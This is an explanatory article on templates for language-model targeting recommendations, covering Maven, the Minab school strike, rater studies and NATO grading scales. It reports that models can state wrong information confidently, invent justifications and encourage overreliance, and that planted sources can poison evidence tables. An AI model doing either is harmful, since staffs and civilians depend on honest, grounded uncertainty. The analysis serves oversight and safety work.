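# Structured Outputs for Language-Model Targeting Recommendations: Prose Rationale, Evidence Tables and Calibrated Scores

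## What do language models write for targeting staffs, and what can go wrong?

A structured hybrid output is a recommendation in a fixed template that combines a short prose rationale, a table of evidence, scores and a list of missing information. Here, a language model, an AI system that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), writes the recommendation for military staffs who work on targets. These staffs now use language models to query intelligence and compare options, and by some accounts to rank targets. A model can write fluently even when its evidence is thin. The template is one proposed safeguard because it reserves a place for the evidence and the doubts, so readers can look for them and notice when they are missing.

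The language model runs inside a decision-support system, software that informs or recommends while a person makes the decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines military decision-support systems by six functions. They take in and organise many kinds of data, generate insights for particular users, let those users build their own displays and reports, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, share a common body of knowledge, and connect directly to older systems. The study's examples of insights include a list of likely threats for an artillery officer, with priorities for engagement and the units best placed to act.

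### From a commander's request to a strike

The targeting process is older than any of this software. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (March 2026), following Shashank Joshi of The Economist, gives the order of work at US Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East:

1. A commander asks for targeting options in a particular scenario.
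2. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite imagery, intercepted signals and other sources. It also draws up "no-strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets with the munitions available.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
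6. Operations staff use the plan to write air tasking orders for the units that will fly.

Defense Department policy requires humans to select every target, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. But the weaponeer, the lawyer and the planners all work from what the intelligence directorate has put in the database. An error there can carry through every later step unless somebody checks the underlying source, which takes time. Planning and coordinating aircraft through the regular air tasking cycle takes 72 hours, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who think AI could shorten that.

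### Maven and its language-model layer

The best-known American decision-support system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pieces together how the system works from public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

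Maven combines many feeds on one map; Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are separate from language models, find possible targets in satellite and drone imagery and mark each with a yellow box. People review the labels. A user can then select a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it. The user can compare these assets by time, distance and fuel, order the strike, and watch its effects. Whether Maven also ranks targets is less certain.

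In the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS puts this at ten times what was possible before Maven. The pace later fell but stayed high. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, spoke of 13,000 targets in 38 days. The number of Maven users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September.

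CSIS also holds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour, but its evidence covers output and manpower and doesn't measure how often targets were wrong. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than 2,000 staff.

Language models came to Maven through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, a layer that connects the system's data to a model from an outside company. The Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list three tools. Maven Threads lets users analyse documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants that can access an organisation's own information and tools. Maven Logic is a no-code tool for building functions that run on a language model. A policy library, also built on a language model, helps staff decide which intelligence they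 may share with allies.

The contribution of language models to targeting is harder to establish. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop courses of action. They can also take in thousands of detections from the vision models and find patterns over time. An anonymous official at the same agency credited them with a fivefold gain in targeting speed on top of the tenfold gain from computer vision. These figures, which CSIS repeats from Manson's book, should probably be treated as insiders' estimates.

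### Does the model recommend targets?

In March 2026, Defense One answered no, or at least not directly. It described Claude, the Anthropic model that Maven used at the time, as a sophisticated interface that helps to synchronise Maven's other modules and simplifies the operator's work. Its first reason was that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment existed before language models did, and that Palantir's platform offered other AI models before Claude reached classified networks. Its second was that Claude, according to Joshi, made no targeting recommendations of its own.

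The history shows that Maven can run without Claude, but it doesn't establish what Claude did once it was added, so the case depends on Joshi's account. Other accounts from the same month go further. Capital Brief relayed a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded, was providing real-time targeting and target prioritisation in Iran. A defence official told MIT Technology Review that generative AI might rank targets, with humans vetting the result, but the official was describing a possible use and did not confirm a current one. The Post's sources were describing Maven as a whole, so the functions they described could come from its vision models or its ranking algorithm. The same is true of Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the site of a school in Minab, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarised.

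Palantir's position is close to Defense One's. Its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said in October that AI is not picking the targets and that targeting is a process (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar has an obvious interest in saying so. He also said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. That person would have about 14 seconds per strike if they looked at each one individually.

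Part of this disagreement is over the word "recommend". Palantir's own material, as CSIS describes it, includes a 2023 demonstration in which an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and receives proposed courses of action. In a company blog post from March 2026, an assistant takes detections from drone sensors and recommends possible next steps. Neither output is a list of targets labelled "strike". But a summary that puts one detection first and leaves another out has already partly ranked them, and the person who vets the result may never see what was left out. For a template, whether people act on the model's text matters more than whether the model is called a recommender.

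The trend toward faster targeting tools is also fairly clear. In June, Tucker (2026) reported on an agentic-AI tool that aims to give US commanders new target options "within seconds".

Maven no longer uses Claude. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that Maven had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. He said its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT, which they liked better, and xAI's Grok, which they found faster, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. In October, Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, with the people who build each application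 choosing among them. Most public descriptions of Maven's language-model layer therefore date from a time when it ran on a different model. Because users can switch models, a test of one model's reliability is also weak evidence of how reliable the text that a staff officer reads next month will be.

### What a paragraph can hide

The known hazards are similar whichever model writes the text. In a 2025 review, CSET warned that language models can mislead users by presenting wrong information confidently, fabricating justifications, and making people more willing to accept a bad recommendation (overreliance). It also warned of automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's output, which it expected stress to affect. The French admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's transformation command, told Defense One (2026) that users need to be able to critique what AI shows them and be sure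 that a "false presentation of things" has not fooled them. The same article found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect the people who use them.

The invented sentence "The compound is probably an active command post" reads well but leaves out most of what a commander would need to know.

"Probably" expresses a likelihood, the probability that a claim is true, but one reader may take it as 55% and another as 90%. The word also doesn't indicate confidence, which is how well founded the estimate is, given the quality and quantity of the evidence. An analyst might put the likelihood at 80% based on a single informant or on five independent sources, but one more report could overturn the first estimate much more easily than the second.

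Even a precise probability may be worthless if the model is poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the claims it rates at 80% prove true. If only 60 out of 100 such claims do, the model is overconfident at that level, and a reader who takes its 80% at face value will be wrong twice as often as expected. Detecting this requires a record of many claims and whether each proved true, which is hard to compile when a strike has destroyed the building a claim was about.

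A schema, which is a machine-readable definition of the fields an output must have and the values each may take, can at least ensure that the numbers are included. For example, it might require a likelihood between 0 and 1, a separate confidence level of low, moderate or high, and a date for every source. Software can use the schema to reject an output that leaves a field empty, but not to check whether evidence supports a likelihood of 0.8.

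### Evidence from Howard University

In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (2026), Nias, Aryal and colleagues, working at Howard University, tried to measure how often a model's advice looks better than its support justifies. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work. They collected 240 pairs of prompts and responses. Some scenarios were maritime or close to military work: deciding from standard procedures whether an approaching object is a ship, whether to engage or withdraw on meeting a friendly vessel, and whether to fight or retreat from a hostile one. The researchers did not try to simulate real doctrine.

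Human raters scored the responses from 1 to 5 on six scales, judging how a decision-maker would be likely to read each response, not only whether it was factually right. Plausibility, actionability, support for understanding and worthiness of follow-up all averaged between 3.4 and 4.2. Grounding transparency (how clearly a response shows its sources, assumptions or other basis) averaged 2.43. "Perceived uncertainty" averaged 2.22. A score of 1 on that scale means that the response signalled no uncertainty, so the low average means that the responses mostly did not indicate their limits.

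Nias and colleagues then averaged plausibility, support for understanding and actionability into one score for surface quality. Its Spearman rank correlation with grounding was 0.54, where 1 would mean that both scores put the responses in the same order. Better-looking responses tended to show their basis more clearly, but there were many exceptions. The concern for a targeting staff is the 14.6% of items, about 35 responses, that combined high surface quality with low grounding.

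Unfortunately the raters did not agree with each other very well. The study used Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement among raters who scored the same items and D_e is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Researchers who code texts usually want at least 0.8, and treat about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Here alpha ran from 0.04 for perceived uncertainty to 0.23 for actionability, with grounding transparency at 0.13. On uncertainty, in other words, the raters disagreed 96% as much as they would have by chance.

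Nias and colleagues read this as real ambiguity in the responses, and suggest that the qualities on which raters diverge may be the riskiest ones for users. That could be right, but a vaguely worded scale would explain the data just as well, and the study design cannot separate the two explanations. For pairs of raters who shared at least five items, average agreement on uncertainty (weighted kappa, where 1 is again perfect) was 0.60, the second highest of the six scales, although uncertainty had the lowest alpha. The paper says the two measures follow the same pattern, but on this scale they don't. Perhaps a few pairs agreed well while the wider pool did not, since the raters overlapped unevenly, which the paper lists as a limitation.

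Rater disagreement affects the averages over all 240 items less than any other result in the study, because random disagreement mostly cancels out over that many responses. The gap of a full point between plausibility and grounding is also large on a five-point scale. The 14.6% figure is much less reliable because it depends on sorting individual responses. With just over three raters per item and an alpha of 0.13, the Spearman–Brown formula for averaging raters gives each response's grounding score a reliability of roughly one third. Noise of that size would move some responses into the "looks good, poorly grounded" category even if plausibility and grounding were perfectly correlated, and it would move others out.

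The prompts set a role, an objective and some constraints. If they had also required sources and a statement of doubts, both of the low scores might have been higher, which is much of the reason to use a template. Higher scores would still not have shown that the responses were correct, because the raters were judging how the text would come across.

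## What would a structured hybrid output contain?

A fictional building shows how the same evidence reads in a paragraph and in a template. A target database lists Building 12, part of a naval compound, as military storage. Before the building can go on a strike list, the staff must decide whether the navy still uses it. A language model has four sources to work from:

- The database entry itself, which an analyst wrote in 2014 from imagery of that year.
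- Satellite imagery from three weeks ago. A fence now separates the building from the rest of the compound, and it has its own entrance from the street. Neither existed in 2014.
- A four-month-old report from an informant, who saw men unloading crates at "the store by the wall". Two buildings in the compound stand by a wall.
- A public directory of schools, which gives a primary school on the same street but no building number.

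### The same case written twice

A fluent model might write this:

> Building 12 is a storage facility within the naval compound and is probably still in military use. A human source recently saw men unloading crates there, which is consistent with its recorded function. New imagery shows the structure intact, with improved perimeter security and controlled access. It is a suitable candidate for the target list.

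The model has invented nothing here, but it describes the fence as "improved perimeter security", although a fence that cuts a building off from a base is better evidence that the base has given the building up. The crates may have gone to the other building. The model also omits the school directory, and a reader can't tell that "storage facility" is based on a 12-year-old entry.

In a template, the same case might look like this:

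| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the navy use Building 12 today? |
| Recommendation | Hold and verify |
| Rationale | The only direct evidence of military use dates from 2014 (row 1). The building now has a fence between it and the base and its own street entrance (row 2). A school may occupy it (row 4). |
| Likelihood of military use | 0.15 |
| Confidence | Low |
| Other explanations | School; other civilian use; shared use; empty |
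| Gaps | Who uses the street entrance? What is the school's exact address? Which building did the informant mean? |
| Next check | Weekday-morning imagery; coordinates for the school. Owner: a named analyst |

The evidence table has one row per source. Plain words stand in here for the fixed grading scales that military staffs use.

| Row | Source | Date of observation | What it shows | Grade | Military use today? |
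|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Database entry | 2014 | Storage inside the compound | Reliable when written | Supports |
| 2 | Satellite imagery | 3 weeks ago | New fence, separate street entrance | Reliable and clear | Contradicts |
| 3 | Informant report | 4 months ago | Crates unloaded at a store "by the wall" | Untested source, unclear location | Unclear |
| 4 | School directory | This year | Primary school on the same street | Usually reliable, unclear location | Contradicts |

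The question is about what the building is today, so the 2014 entry is only indirect evidence. The paragraph mostly covers what the building was, on the assumption that this is still true.

The last column of the evidence table requires the model to state a judgement on each source. The model could still mislabel the fence as "supports", but a reader can see the observation in the same row and disagree with the label. In the paragraph, the adjective "improved" conveys the same judgement, but few readers would look for it there.

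The likelihood field depends heavily on the dates, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose that 95% of database entries are right when an analyst writes them, and that 3% of military buildings pass to civilian use each year. After 12 years, the entry alone gives a probability of

0.95 × 0.97¹² ≈ 0.66

that the building is still military, which is odds of about 1.9 to 1. Suppose also that a new fence and entrance are four times as likely on a building the navy has given up as on one it still uses, and that the school listing is three times as likely. If the two clues are independent, the odds fall to 1.9 × 1/4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.16, which is a probability of about 14%. The informant's report changes nothing, because crates going to the other building would be just as likely either way.

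These rates are made up, and the result depends heavily on them. If only 1% of buildings change use each year, the result is 31%. If both clues are half as telling, it is 39%. Confidence is therefore low, and reporting it in a separate field shows the reader that 0.15 is a rough estimate. A language model may also write "0.15" without doing any calculation.

Gap entries name missing information that could change the judgement. They are useful mainly when somebody can act on them, so the example gives each one a next check and an owner. Waiting also does little harm in the example, because the target is a building and will still be there tomorrow. A missile launcher may drive away within the hour, so "hold and verify" could mean losing the target, and people would soon stop reading the output of a template that returned it for every doubtful case.

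The comparison is somewhat unfair to prose. A careful analyst could fit everything the template contains into five good sentences, and a model could fill in the template badly by leaving out the school directory and giving a score of 0.85. The template only makes such an omission easier to notice, and only if the reader knows which rows to expect.

### What the published proposals add

Most published proposals concern intelligence or security reporting in general, not targeting. The closest in form is Zeltser's *A Report Template for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, which puts a table of key findings at the top of the report and pairs each finding with a confidence rating and a question for the reader to decide. A methodology section lists the sources, gaps and analytic techniques. A shorter companion brief goes to decision-makers.

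Zeltser's template would need two changes for use with targets. It gives likelihoods only for claims about the future, so a claim about a building's present use would get only a confidence rating. It also makes the comparison of competing hypotheses optional, for cases where more than one viable hypothesis remains. An analyst who has opened only the database entry for Building 12 has one viable hypothesis, that the building is used for storage, and would skip the comparison even though this case needs it.

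*Trusting Sources and Machines* (2026) explores how a retrieval-augmented generation system, in which software fetches documents and a language model writes an answer from them, could convey uncertainty about both the documents and the model's synthesis of them. The paper comes from the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research partnership between US intelligence and North Carolina State University. The evidence table above does not address uncertainty about the model's synthesis. For Building 12, the grade in row 4 shows how far to trust the school directory, but the model may have copied the wrong street from it. A template for language models therefore probably needs another column, with the exact passage the model relied on and a note of whether anyone has opened the original.

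The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a 2026 article by practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programmes, goes further and proposes replacing the finished report with a structured record of the analysis as the main product. When analysts judge how reliable a source is, how credible its information is, or how much weight it should carry, they would enter the judgement as data at that point. The record would also show each item's source, the system action that surfaced it, and every analyst decision that affected it.

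Nobody could revise an entry afterwards, so the team could score it once the truth was known. The article suggests the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better. If Building 12 turns out to be a school, an estimate of 0.15 scores 0.02 and an estimate of 0.85 scores 0.72. The practitioners don't claim that the record itself makes analysts more accurate, and they say they have yet to demonstrate the approach over a long track record.

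Their system leaves the judgements to people. They accept that models can produce fluent reasoning, but they don't trust a model's account of why it reached a conclusion. If they are right, the rationale field may not show how the model reached its recommendation. The rationale for Building 12 is useful even if the model arrived at "hold and verify" in some other way, because readers can check the row each reason points to, whereas they would have to take a rationale that cites no rows on trust.

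The Princeton senior thesis *Trust but Verify* (2026) proposes system design principles to reduce the mismatch between how language models behave and what intelligence work needs. It tests them on a platform that monitors posts on X and analyses geopolitical events in real time. System design affected the results, but the platform remained weak at producing analysis and at handling adversarial content. The weakness with adversarial content matters particularly for evidence tables, because a planted source gets a row that looks like any other. An enemy who knows that staffs consult school directories could add a false school to one, or feed an informant a false story about crates.

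### One rating or several fields?

Designers disagree most about how much of this a decision-maker should see. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for showing little. The study, conducted by the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute for GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, draws on interviews with analysts and officials and a tabletop exercise in which senior officials had to act on AI-derived intelligence.

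Under their proposal, an analyst starts with many measures of a model's performance, such as its error rates, and with details of where the model and its training data came from. The analyst reduces these to the model's accuracy and its historic consistency, then combines the two into one "statistical confidence" rating. That rating helps the analyst choose the words for probability and confidence in the final assessment. The decision-maker reads a plain judgement and can ask for a technical annex.

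The exercise gives some support to this. Technical knowledge varied widely among the officials, and those who had it led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it. One participant felt unable to decide because they knew too little about AI. Only a minority asked for details such as how developers had trained and evaluated the model. A decision-maker who reads a lot about one tool may also give it too much weight and discard other sources. The exercise shows that technical detail can hinder decision-making, but it does not show that a single rating leads to better decisions, because it did not compare one with a fuller display.

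A single rating can also hide what is wrong with the evidence. Suppose Building 30 has excellent recent imagery, but two informants disagree about which unit occupies it. It might be rated "low", just like Building 12, but a weekday photograph would help a lot with Building 12, while another photograph of Building 30 would add almost nothing. Averaging quality scores is even worse. If the four sources on Building 12 scored 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, their average would be a respectable 0.73, even though the two best sources support opposite conclusions.

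The rating's usefulness also depends on what it measures and who produces it. Air Force Times describes an earlier Air Force targeting system that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while rating its own confidence at 90%. Hughes and colleagues would have analysts work from measured error rates, which are much safer than a model's rating of itself. But those error rates describe the model, and the problem with Building 12 is in the data, so even an accurate, consistent model would repeat the 2014 entry.

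In the CETaS scheme, the all-source analyst between the model and the decision-maker is responsible for catching the stale entry. This is probably the main problem for targeting, because the pace of planning may leave that analyst no time to check.

Both sides would keep the detail but differ over what a reader sees first. The Cipher Brief expects customers to query the stored judgements through dashboards and chat, not to read them all. A sensible compromise is to shorten the display, keep the full record, and move the model's performance figures to the annex. The recommendation, likelihood, confidence, date of the oldest decisive source and most important gap would stay at the top, because detail available on request protects only readers who already suspect they should ask. Nothing in the fluent paragraph about Building 12 would prompt anyone to ask how old the entry was.

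### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school, beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base in Minab. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The case is similar enough to Building 12 that the template can be tested on it.

The Pentagon's full findings still appear to be unpublished in early December 2026. An initial military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In March, The New York Times (2026) described preliminary findings that Central Command had built the strike coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. An independent investigator gave Central Command a report in April. Advisers to the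 defence secretary told staff in October that the report would be withheld until after the November 3 elections at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg.

What follows therefore rests largely on anonymous officials, who don't agree on everything. One person told the Washington Post that the target list had the building as a factory, while another spoke of an arms depot in the same area, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Two Chinese-language summaries of US reporting, 袁 (2026), in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, and 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), together give this sequence:

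- 2013: satellite imagery shows the school building and the base in one compound.
- 2016: imagery shows a fence between them and a separate entrance to the school.
- 2018: commercial imagery shows brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.
- 2019: a US intelligence analyst notes the change in a system with no connection to the main target database.
- December 2025: imagery appears to show people playing in the school yard.

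None of this requires a language model, and the public evidence does not show that one caused the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently played no decisive role, and points to data maintenance and decisions along the whole chain. Investigators reportedly criticized overreliance on AI, but their criticism concerns Maven as a platform, which some Central Command staff expected to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Stale target data also caused disasters well before this software existed. TRT World recalls the 1999 American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, after which the CIA's director told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its workforce was spread thin.

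The useful question is what a template would have shown if a staff had used one. The answer depends almost entirely on which sources reached it:

| Field | Filled from the target database alone | Filled from all the reported sources |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence rows | One row, which supports military use | Several rows, most of which contradict it |
| Source grade | High, as an official record | High for the old observation, but out of date |
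| Likelihood of military use | High | Very low |
| Rationale | The building belongs to the base | The building has been separate since about 2016 |
| Gaps | Perhaps none | Why do the 2019 note and the record disagree? |

With the database alone, most fields would have repeated the error and made it look more rigorous. The grade would have been especially misleading, because it would have reflected the general reliability of an official database even though this entry was stale. A model asked to list gaps could not have named the 2019 note, because it would have had no sign that the note existed.

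A fixed list of required rows would have had a better chance. The template could have required recent imagery and a search of public civilian listings for every building, with a visible blank where nobody had looked. The staff would then not have needed to know about the analyst's note. An Associated Press analysis, carried in WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*, found features visible from the air that could have identified the school as a civilian site.

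The date field could have exposed the error or concealed it, depending on its definition. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote in a July letter to the defence secretary that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after the analyst's 2019 warning. If so, a field for the date of last validation might have held a recent date and concealed the error. The template should record the date on which somebody last observed the building, and renewing the paperwork should not change it.

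But warnings about old data reportedly did appear, which is the most awkward fact for the template. According to CNN's sources, both of the military's target databases showed that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, reports that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. Analysts had meanwhile prioritized mobile targets such as missile launchers and left many fixed ones for later. Commanders might also have bypassed a template field showing an old date.

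A stricter template could link the fields, so that when a decisive source is older than a set age, the only recommendation allowed is "hold and verify" unless a named officer overrides the rule. That would leave a record of who accepted the risk, but the staff would still need time to verify the targets. If 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets were marked as holds and each took two hours to check, the checks would take 600 hours, or 25 analysts working around the clock for a day. A command that had not planned for this would be under strong pressure to override.

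The "next check" field needs an owner for a similar reason. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to catch stale data, but a Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Each side could assume the check was someone else's job. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence.

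No fielded targeting system is publicly known to use a template like the one for Building 12. Neither CSIS's account of Maven's interface nor a Pentagon official's description of it in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* mentions a table with a row per source, separate likelihood and confidence fields, or a list of gaps. A unit could still have built such a template in Maven Agent Studio without announcing it.

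## What do military reporting formats offer?

Armed forces dealt with confident reports based on little evidence long before language models existed, and several of their reporting formats already contain parts of the Building 12 template.

The simplest is the SALUTE report, which a soldier sends after seeing something of interest. The letters stand for size, activity, location, unit, time and equipment. Suppose an observer watches the new street entrance of Building 12 on a weekday morning:

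| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Size | About 60 people |
| Activity | Entering through the street gate |
| Location | Street entrance of Building 12, with map coordinates |
| Unit | None identified; mostly children, a few adults in civilian clothes |
| Time | 07:40 to 08:05 today |
| Equipment | School bags; no weapons seen |

A tired soldier who works through SALUTE's six fields is less likely to forget the time or the place, and a headquarters that receives fifty such reports can compare them field by field. The time field records when the observation was made, which is the most important date in a target record. But SALUTE has no field for what the observation means or how far to trust the observer, so it is a better model for a row in an evidence table than for a recommendation.

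"Bottom line up front" is a rule for staff writing that puts the conclusion or request first and the reasons after it. A commander who reads only the first line about Building 12 would see "Hold and verify, because a school may occupy the building." *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) usually called ICD 203, sets a similar rule for US intelligence analysts, whose products should present their main message up front. This order saves the reader time, but a wrong conclusion, such as "It is a suitable candidate for the target list," fits on the first line just as easily.

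Many intelligence reports also keep apart what the source reported, what the reporting officer makes of it, and what neither of them knows. For the informant near Building 12, that might give:

- Fact: four months ago, the informant saw men unloading crates at "the store by the wall".
- Comment: the reporting officer believes this was Building 12, which the target database lists as storage.
- Gap: two buildings stand by a wall, and nobody has asked the informant which one.

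The fluent paragraph about Building 12 said that a human source had seen men unloading crates "there". The word "there" presented the officer's guess about the location as something the source had seen.

### Letters and numbers

NATO forces grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. Pangea Research's *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System* explains that the letter reflects the source's history and the number reflects the particular report. A B2 tag therefore means that the source has a strong record and that the information fits other reporting but has not been independently confirmed.

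The wording varies a little between manuals. The labels below combine a US Army matrix, which *Intelligence source and information reliability* reproduces, with an older Army version of the number scale.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by independent sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
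| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Two competent graders could read these labels and still tag the four sources on Building 12 differently:

| Source | First grader | Second grader | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry, 2014 | A2 | A4 | Is the claim about 2014 or about today? |
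| Satellite imagery | A1 | A2 | Does a clear image still need a second source? |
| Informant report | F6 | D3 | Does "untested" mean unknown or doubtful? Is the location too vague to judge? |
| School directory | B2 | B3 | Is the claim that a school is on the street, or in Building 12? |

For the database entry and the directory, the graders agree about the evidence but are grading different claims. A2 is a fair grade for what an analyst saw in 2014, but it is dangerous if read as a grade for what the building is today. A template can remove much of this disagreement by attaching the grade only to the dated observation and using a separate column for how that observation bears on the question.

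F and 6 also cause problems for software because they look like the lowest ratings on their scales but represent missing values. A program that converts the letters A to F into scores from 6 to 1 would rank an untested informant below one with a history of false reports.

A rating of 1 is reliable only if the sources are independent. If a base map and an old briefing both copied the 2014 entry, Building 12 would seem to have three sources for military use when it has one. A person who knows where the briefing came from might notice, but a language model given three matching documents may have no information showing that they share an origin.

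### Do graders keep the scales apart?

The US Army began testing the system in the 1960s. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) summarises a 1968 study by Baker, McKendry and Mace of reports from a field exercise. Fewer than half of the reports had any rating. Of the rated reports, 87% had matching positions on the two scales (A1, B2, C3 and so on), and 74% were B2.

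With 36 possible tags, a tag could carry up to 5.2 bits of information, but the reported shares allow at most about 2 bits, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. A reader deciding which of ten reports to check first would probably have found seven or eight of them marked B2.

Some of the overlap is legitimate, because a source that is usually right sends reports that are usually true, so B and 2 should often appear together. But when a grader knows nothing else about a report and bases the number on the letter, a reader who sees B2 wrongly counts the source's record twice.

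In a follow-on study, Baker and Mace compared ratings by officers on an intelligence course with the school's own answers. The officers differed from the school about 15% of the time on the source and 49% on the information. Giving them a flow diagram that broke the rating into simple questions did not help, which suggests that more structure may not fix a poorly defined judgement.

Samet then studied how officers read the tags. The subjects were 37 Army captains close to finishing an intelligence course, 21 of whom had used the scales before. In two sessions two weeks apart, they chose the report more likely to be true in each of 100 pairs, and gave numerical probabilities for individual grades and for combinations. About a quarter treated the scales as independent, while the rest treated a good source rating as a strong sign of a good information rating. The information rating influenced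 whether the captains believed a report much more than the source rating did.

Each captain was fairly consistent, but different captains attached very different probabilities to the same tag. A grader and a reader could therefore interpret C3 differently without knowing it. The real spread may have been wider, since Samet excluded 12 officers whose answers were incoherent. The study is small, old and limited to one group, though the labels have changed little since.

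In 2019, Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence analysis, criticised the same vagueness. The scale doesn't define how often a "usually reliable" source must be right. They also suggested that B2 is popular because it presents a report as valuable without making the grader look overconfident. This is plausible, and it would mean that training alone won't spread the grades out, because B2 is the safest answer for the grader.

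Samet's remedy was a single number for the probability that a report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. That would remove the double counting, but like any single rating, it would not show the reason for the doubt. A few words beside the grade, such as "untested source, unclear location", would show the reason with little extra effort.

### The two US directives

ICD 203 covers how analysts reason and write, and a companion directive, ICD 206, covers how they cite. ICD 203 includes a scale of probability words, but most of it concerns other matters. Four of its requirements correspond closely to fields in the template:

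| Subject | What ICD 203 asks of analysts | Applied to Building 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Describe their quality and credibility, including the age of the information and whether it is still current | The only direct evidence of military use is 12 years old |
| Assumptions | State those that hold up the argument or bridge a gap, and explain what follows if they are wrong | "The use has not changed since 2014"; if it has, the building may be a school |
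| Alternatives | Identify and assess plausible rival explanations | School, other civilian use, shared use, empty |
| Gaps | Identify critical gaps and work with collectors to fill them | Who uses the street entrance? Request weekday imagery |

In ICD 203, ODNI treats alternatives as particularly important when an unlikely event would have a high impact. An analyst who thought there was a 5% chance of a school in Building 12 would still have good reason to record that possibility. This standard is stricter than Zeltser's template, where comparing alternatives is optional.

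Analysts should also acknowledge significant contrary information, name indicators that would change a judgement, and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. They should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, which counts against a template that always produces "hold and verify". They may present all of a product's content visually, so the directive already allows a recommendation made up mostly of tables.

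These provisions mostly use "should", while ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the text of ICD 206, more often uses "shall". Analysts must add a numbered citation whenever they cite a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The citation includes the originator, a date and an identifier that lets a reader find the source, and it should point to the most original source available. For Building 12, that means the 2014 imagery report or database record, not a later briefing that repeats it.

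A "source descriptor" accompanies the citation and briefly explains what affects the source's quality. Analysts use one, for example, when the information is much older or newer than the publication that contains it, which would cover a revalidated record like the one reported in the Minab case. For intelligence sources, analysts must take the descriptor from the source document and must note any substantial change they make and give a reason for it.

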